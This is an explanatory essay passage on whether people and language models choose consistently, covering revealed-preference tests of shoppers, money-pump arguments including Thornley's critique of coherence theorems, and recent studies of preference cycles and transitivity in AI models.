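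Low statistical power is easier to avoid. Random shoppers nearly always passed the test in Echenique and colleagues' data, but they rarely came close to passing in the Chinese data. When Chen and colleagues simulated random spending on each customer's budgets, the average simulated score was above 0.9 for only 6% of customers. The real customers averaged 0.946, which shows that they chose more consistently than random shoppers would, even if many of them would fail the stricter shuffling test.

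### Consistency and household wealth

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) provides the best-known evidence that consistency matters outside the laboratory. Its participants were 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant divided points between two accounts under 25 different budgets, and a random draw decided which account paid. The average CCEI was 0.881, so a typical participant wasted up to 12% of the budget.

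The studies only partly agree about which groups are less consistent:

| Study | Less consistent groups |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, experiment | Older people, women (in an early version of the study), and people with low incomes or little education |
| Echenique and colleagues, food purchases | Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households |
| Crawford and Pless, daily purchases | Older shoppers and women; education made no difference, and richer households were slightly less consistent until the analysis included money worries |
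| Chen and colleagues, supermarket purchases | People who shopped less often; age, income and education made no clear difference |

Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. When the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, after accounting for current income, education, occupation and family structure. Choi and colleagues interpret the scores as a measure of decision-making ability, which would affect the many choices that determine how much a family saves.

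But Choi and colleagues did not assign consistency at random, so the link between consistency and wealth could have other causes. Wealth may make people more consistent, because people with savings get more practice at dividing money between risky assets, which is close to the task in the experiment. Careful people may also both concentrate on an experiment and pay their bills on time. Choi and colleagues looked for hidden causes like these by adding measures of past income, risk tolerance and personality. If hidden differences between people produced the link, these measures should have weakened it, but the estimate hardly changed. This makes some alternatives less likely, but it cannot exclude a cause unrelated to anything they measured, such as an inheritance.

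The Chinese results are another reason for caution, since a general decision-making ability should have been visible in supermarket purchases too. Investing may have more in common with the token task than buying vegetables does. The wealth result is also not evidence about cyclic preferences in particular. Crawford and Pless note that transitivity adds nothing to the test when there are only two goods, because any violation then includes a direct contradiction between two choices.

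### The money pump

Philosophers have a more direct argument that inconsistency is harmful. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and would pay at least 10 cents for each improvement. She starts with cocoa. She gives a trader her cocoa and 10 cents for coffee, then the coffee and 10 cents for tea, then the tea and 10 cents for cocoa. She has her cocoa back and is 30 cents poorer, and the trader can begin again if nothing stops him. Choi and colleagues accept this argument, writing that it is possible to pump an indefinite amount of money out of someone with intransitive choices.

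To make money this way, the trader has to know the woman's preferences, and they have to stay the same while he trades. People's choices in experiments waver, and Regenwetter and colleagues found few stable cycles, so a real trader would often guess wrong. The woman must also keep trading after she has seen that she is losing money.

Foresight can protect her too. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance, and the trading ends as soon as she refuses one. She can reason backwards from the last offer:

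- If she has tea at the end, she will pay for cocoa.
- Accepting tea at the second offer therefore means finishing with cocoa and 30 cents less. She would rather keep her coffee, so she will refuse.
- Accepting the first offer therefore gets her coffee for 10 cents, which she prefers to her cocoa.

She makes one trade that she is happy with and then stops. Philosophers have since designed more elaborate money pumps meant to work on people who know every offer in advance. In a 2022 book, Johan Gustafsson presents one for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

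Economists disagree about whether traders who exploit people's violations of GARP would drive those people out of the market, and Echenique and colleagues take no side.

### Incomplete preferences without losses

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no money pump gives an agent a compelling reason to have complete preferences. He is responding to writers on AI safety who claim that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility because they would otherwise choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

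Thornley first objects that none of the theorems these writers cite establishes their claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The "complete class theorem" does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can lose money for certain, but they do not restrict that person's preferences.

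He then considers a money pump that Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The graduate who cannot rank a career in law against one in music has an offer from a law firm and can give it up for a place in an orchestra. If she does, the firm will offer her the same job again at a salary $1,000 lower. She cannot rank the orchestra against either version of the law job, so her preferences allow her to take the orchestra place and then switch back. She would end up with a job plainly worse than the one she gave up.

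But her preferences don't make her do this. Thornley proposes that she protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she gives up the law job, she will then refuse the lower salary and stay with the orchestra.

He also argues that this policy never forces her to act against her preferences. That could happen only if every option left to her were worse than one she had turned down, and an agent who thinks ahead would have foreseen this and not turned that option down. The argument requires that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming, and that she can reason backwards from the last one. It therefore does not defend cyclic preferences. But Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms rely on completeness, so Thornley thinks they do not compel an agent with incomplete preferences to satisfy those axioms.

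A defender of completeness can reply that real agents seldom know what offers are coming. Suppose a woman cannot compare money with free time. On Monday she turns down $50 for an extra hour of work, and on Tuesday she turns down someone's offer to do an hour of her chores for $20. If she had accepted both, she would have had just as much free time and $30 more. Under Thornley's policy, she would have accepted at least one of the offers if she had known about both on Monday. But someone who puts a fixed price on an hour of her time can avoid this loss without knowing what offers are coming. If she turns down $50 for an hour, she values it at $50 or more, so she will pay $20 to get one back.

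Thornley would blame this loss on the woman's ignorance of the offers, not on her preferences. This is a fair answer to the question of whether her preferences are irrational. It is less helpful to an agent with limited information, who cannot choose to know more but might be able to settle on a price for her time. The policy also requires her to remember the options she has turned down, and limited agents have limited memory.

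The policy does not turn the graduate into an expected utility maximizer, because no single ranking of the jobs has to fit what she would do in both of the following situations. Once she has chosen the orchestra over the full law salary, she refuses the lower one, as if her preferences were complete and she preferred music. But if she had started with the orchestra and never had the better law offer, she could have taken the lower salary without breaking the policy.

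### Looking for the costs

Even a sound money pump argument shows only that an inconsistent agent could lose money. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed the evidence on whether people who violate rules such as transitivity do worse in life. They found little evidence that they do, and argued that consistency should not be a universal standard of rationality and that how well a decision strategy works in its environment matters more.

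Few researchers have measured both people's consistency and how their lives turn out, so the scarcity of evidence that inconsistency does harm is not strong evidence that it is harmless. In an important exception, Choi and colleagues found that more consistent people tended to be wealthier. But the same carelessness could make people both contradict themselves and save too little, which would produce this link even if inconsistency itself cost nothing. Contradictory grocery choices probably have little effect on wealth, since the losses in the American food data are small. Mistakes about mortgages or pensions could cost far more, but people make those decisions too rarely for a GARP test to reveal much about their consistency.

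Consistency can even leave people worse off, as it did Camara's agent who treated every decision separately. Researchers could test whether ordinary people would gain from being more consistent by teaching a random half of a group to notice and resolve their contradictions, as the Cornell students did with their retirement plans. They could then compare how much each half saves over the following years.

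## Tests of language models

A language model is a program that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. Unlike a person, who may remember an earlier answer, it can start afresh with every question, so researchers can give it the same choice many times. They can also compare models of different sizes and turn a model's written reasoning on or off. When they say that a model prefers one option to another, they usually mean only that it chooses that option more often.

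The earliest tests covered a narrow range of decisions. The STEER benchmark of 2024 asked models multiple-choice questions about economic decisions, which test whether a model knows the right answers more than whether its own choices are consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 made choices under budget constraints and came close to satisfying the axioms of revealed preference. Researchers have since asked models about a much wider range of outcomes, with conflicting results.

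### Ranking 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and asked which event each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and then ten more times with the options swapped. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they tested only some of the pairs, concentrating on those where the model's preference seemed close.

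They then fitted a utility function with noise, in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin toss. Models that did better on a broad knowledge exam had fewer cycles, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. The value they put on a lottery was also closer to its expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. However, all the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and larger models often differ from smaller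 ones in training as well as size.

### Always choosing "A"

Some models choose "A" whichever option is listed first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret always choosing "A" as a sign of indifference, which the model has no other way to express. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict the model's other choices better.

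*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides some support for this interpretation. In the study, 12 models chose between two identical investment portfolios, and seven of them put about 99% or more of the probability on one of the two labels. But a model might also answer "always A" when it cannot compare two options, like the graduate choosing between law and music. An extra $100 should make GPT-4o take the money if it is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, but it might still answer "A" if it cannot compare them. The sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish these two cases.

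Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, allow the answer "Indifferent" and count an answer that depends on order as a violation of completeness. The earlier study counted the same behaviour as a tie. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), models facing a moral dilemma can also answer "Equal" or "Depends". The researchers leave these answers out of the ranking and report their frequency separately.

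Researchers disagree about how much structure remains in models' answers after correcting for the order and labels of the answer options. According to *GYROval* (2026), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that corrected answers to survey questions were close to random, while Moore and colleagues found that models answered fairly consistently across multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

### How averaging can hide cycles

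Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two short stories described the worse moral violation. Each story was about the violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. The researchers used six sets of stories of different severity and presented each set in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer instead of asking repeatedly.

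In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Coin tosses would produce such a ranking in only about one set in 400. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

Swapping the order of the stories also changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as worst in one order and second least bad in the other. Position alone can cause such a reversal. If the pairs follow a fixed list, a model that always picks the first story produces a transitive ranking, which reverses when the stories swap places.

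When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. A small example shows how averaging can produce a ranking that appears in none of the sets. Its percentages are the chance that a model calls the first violation worse.

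| | Cruelty over betrayal | Betrayal over sacrilege | Cruelty over sacrilege | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Swapped order | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | Cruelty, then betrayal, then sacrilege |

This is the reverse of what happened to the student with three meeting places, whose transitive preferences looked cyclic when he pooled them. Averaging over two orders is a reasonable correction if position adds the same advantage every time, but it is misleading if the order changes how the model compares the options. Also, a user who asks only once never sees the average.

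### Making an outcome better

A utility function that fits one set of choices may not fit another. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by using a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used. If a model prefers a law that protects a forest over a new library, for example, it should be at least as likely to choose the law when the law also restores the forest's wildlife.

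The researchers compared all seven versions of each outcome with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. For each of the 30, they checked whether the model chose the original outcome at least as often each time it improved. This held in only 59.5% of cases, averaged over 16 models and settings. The table shows the models they tested both with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
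|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Size had no clear effect, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both settings. Ajayi and colleagues therefore doubt that coherence simply grows with scale.

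Their test is very strict. A model fails if it chooses the law over the library 90% of the time but the improved law over the library only 80% of the time, even though it prefers both laws to the library and its preferences contain no cycle. The models preferred the better version in about 97% of direct comparisons, so a drop like this violates strong stochastic transitivity, as people's choices often do. The two studies are therefore compatible, since cycles can be rare while smaller inconsistencies are common.

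The test is lenient in that a model also passes if its choices don't change at all. In many cases, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the better versions about as often as the worse ones. With reasoning on, its choices showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of cases, compared with an average of 77% for all models. Its high score may partly reflect a weak response to the improvements.

### Noise or several rankings

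Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, also found violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They asked seven models which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and they presented every pair in four wordings and both orders. In nearly all cases they could reject the idea that a model had a single ranking with independent noise. The violations remained when they looked at one wording and one order at a time.

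In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several transitive rankings, perhaps because it learned from millions of people with different values, and that each answer draws on one of them. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

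But the mixture could also come from a model knowing some facts well and guessing at others, rather than from different values. Describing Qwen 2.5 14B's choices took the equivalent of about 4.5 rankings for half-lives and only 2.8 for the moral dilemmas, even though half-lives have correct answers. Wasson and colleagues also found that a mixture of transitive rankings could account exactly for their models' choices in only 13 of 60 sets.

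### Harder tasks and larger models

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines a different kind of incoherence by dividing a model's errors into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the tendency to make different ones. It tests whether more intelligent systems pursue any single goal less consistently, and how the balance between bias and variance changes with model size and task complexity. In an artificial environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

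Variance can account for a larger share of a larger model's error without the model behaving more erratically. Suppose bias contributes 8 units of error and variance 2 in a small model, while each contributes 1 in a large model. The share due to variance rises from 20% to 50%, but the variance itself halves. A model can also make varied mistakes without having cyclic preferences, so these results do not contradict the finding that cycles become rarer.

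### Stable rankings or learned answers

Tak and colleagues tested whether language models comply with all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. To test continuity, for example, they gave models a choice between $20 for certain and a lottery that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of winning $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the lottery only once. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than those that did not.

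This may show only that reasoning helps with arithmetic. In the tests of continuity and independence, the instructions told the model to maximize its monetary gain. One of the independence questions offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is never worse, so even people who show the common ratio effect would choose it.

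When a prompt states no goal, a model may also respond to the question's apparent purpose. Given a choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote that the user might be testing it and that an AI cannot receive money, and answered "Indifferent".

Some of the models' choices do not resemble textbook answers. Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell a mug or another small object and the highest price they would pay for one. People usually ask for more than they would pay, but every model's selling price was lower than its buying price on average. An agent that would sell a mug for $8 and buy it back for $10 would lose $2 each time, so a trader could easily use it as a money pump.

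There is also no textbook answer to whether a parrot is better than property rights for AIs, but a model could still have learned from its training texts what people tend to say about such things. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models rank outcomes more similarly to one another, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. A learned ranking can still be stable, and people also learn many of their values from others. It is easier to judge stability by checking whether the ranking predicts choices in new situations. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

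The wording of a prompt can also change how a model ranks its options. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, it stopped gambling almost entirely, but its score on the axioms fell only slightly. A model can therefore have consistent preferences within one conversation and different ones in the next.

### Do richer representations bring more violations?

Turning on reasoning gives a model more computation without changing what it has learned, so comparing a model with and without reasoning is a fairly direct test of whether limited resources cause violations. Reasoning usually reduced violations, as this hypothesis predicts. Comparing small and large models is less informative, because a larger model uses more computation and probably also distinguishes more features of each option.

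One result seems to support the opposite hypothesis, that richer representations make consistency harder. Buchanan and Foster tested independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) by adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. In each of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the larger model scored lower on IIA. By contrast, 11 of their 12 models satisfied transitivity in at least 95% of the relevant cases.

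However, the IIA score depends on the ratio of the two choice probabilities. A model whose probability of choosing one portfolio falls from 99.9% to 98.5% gets about the same low score as one whose probability rises from 50% to 94%. The larger models in these families reacted more sharply to differences between portfolios, which could explain their lower scores even if their choices changed very little.

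Differences between topics are better evidence for the richer-representation hypothesis. In the experiment by Ajayi and colleagues, models without reasoning passed 68% of the tests about life and species, but only 40% of those about religion and 38% of those about personal freedom. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about religion and freedom in their training texts. If so, a model has more conflicting considerations to reconcile on these topics, and extra computation helps little. But the 100 outcomes covered 12 topics, an average of only about eight each. The topics may also differ in other ways, such as how easily a writer can slightly improve an outcome without changing anything else.
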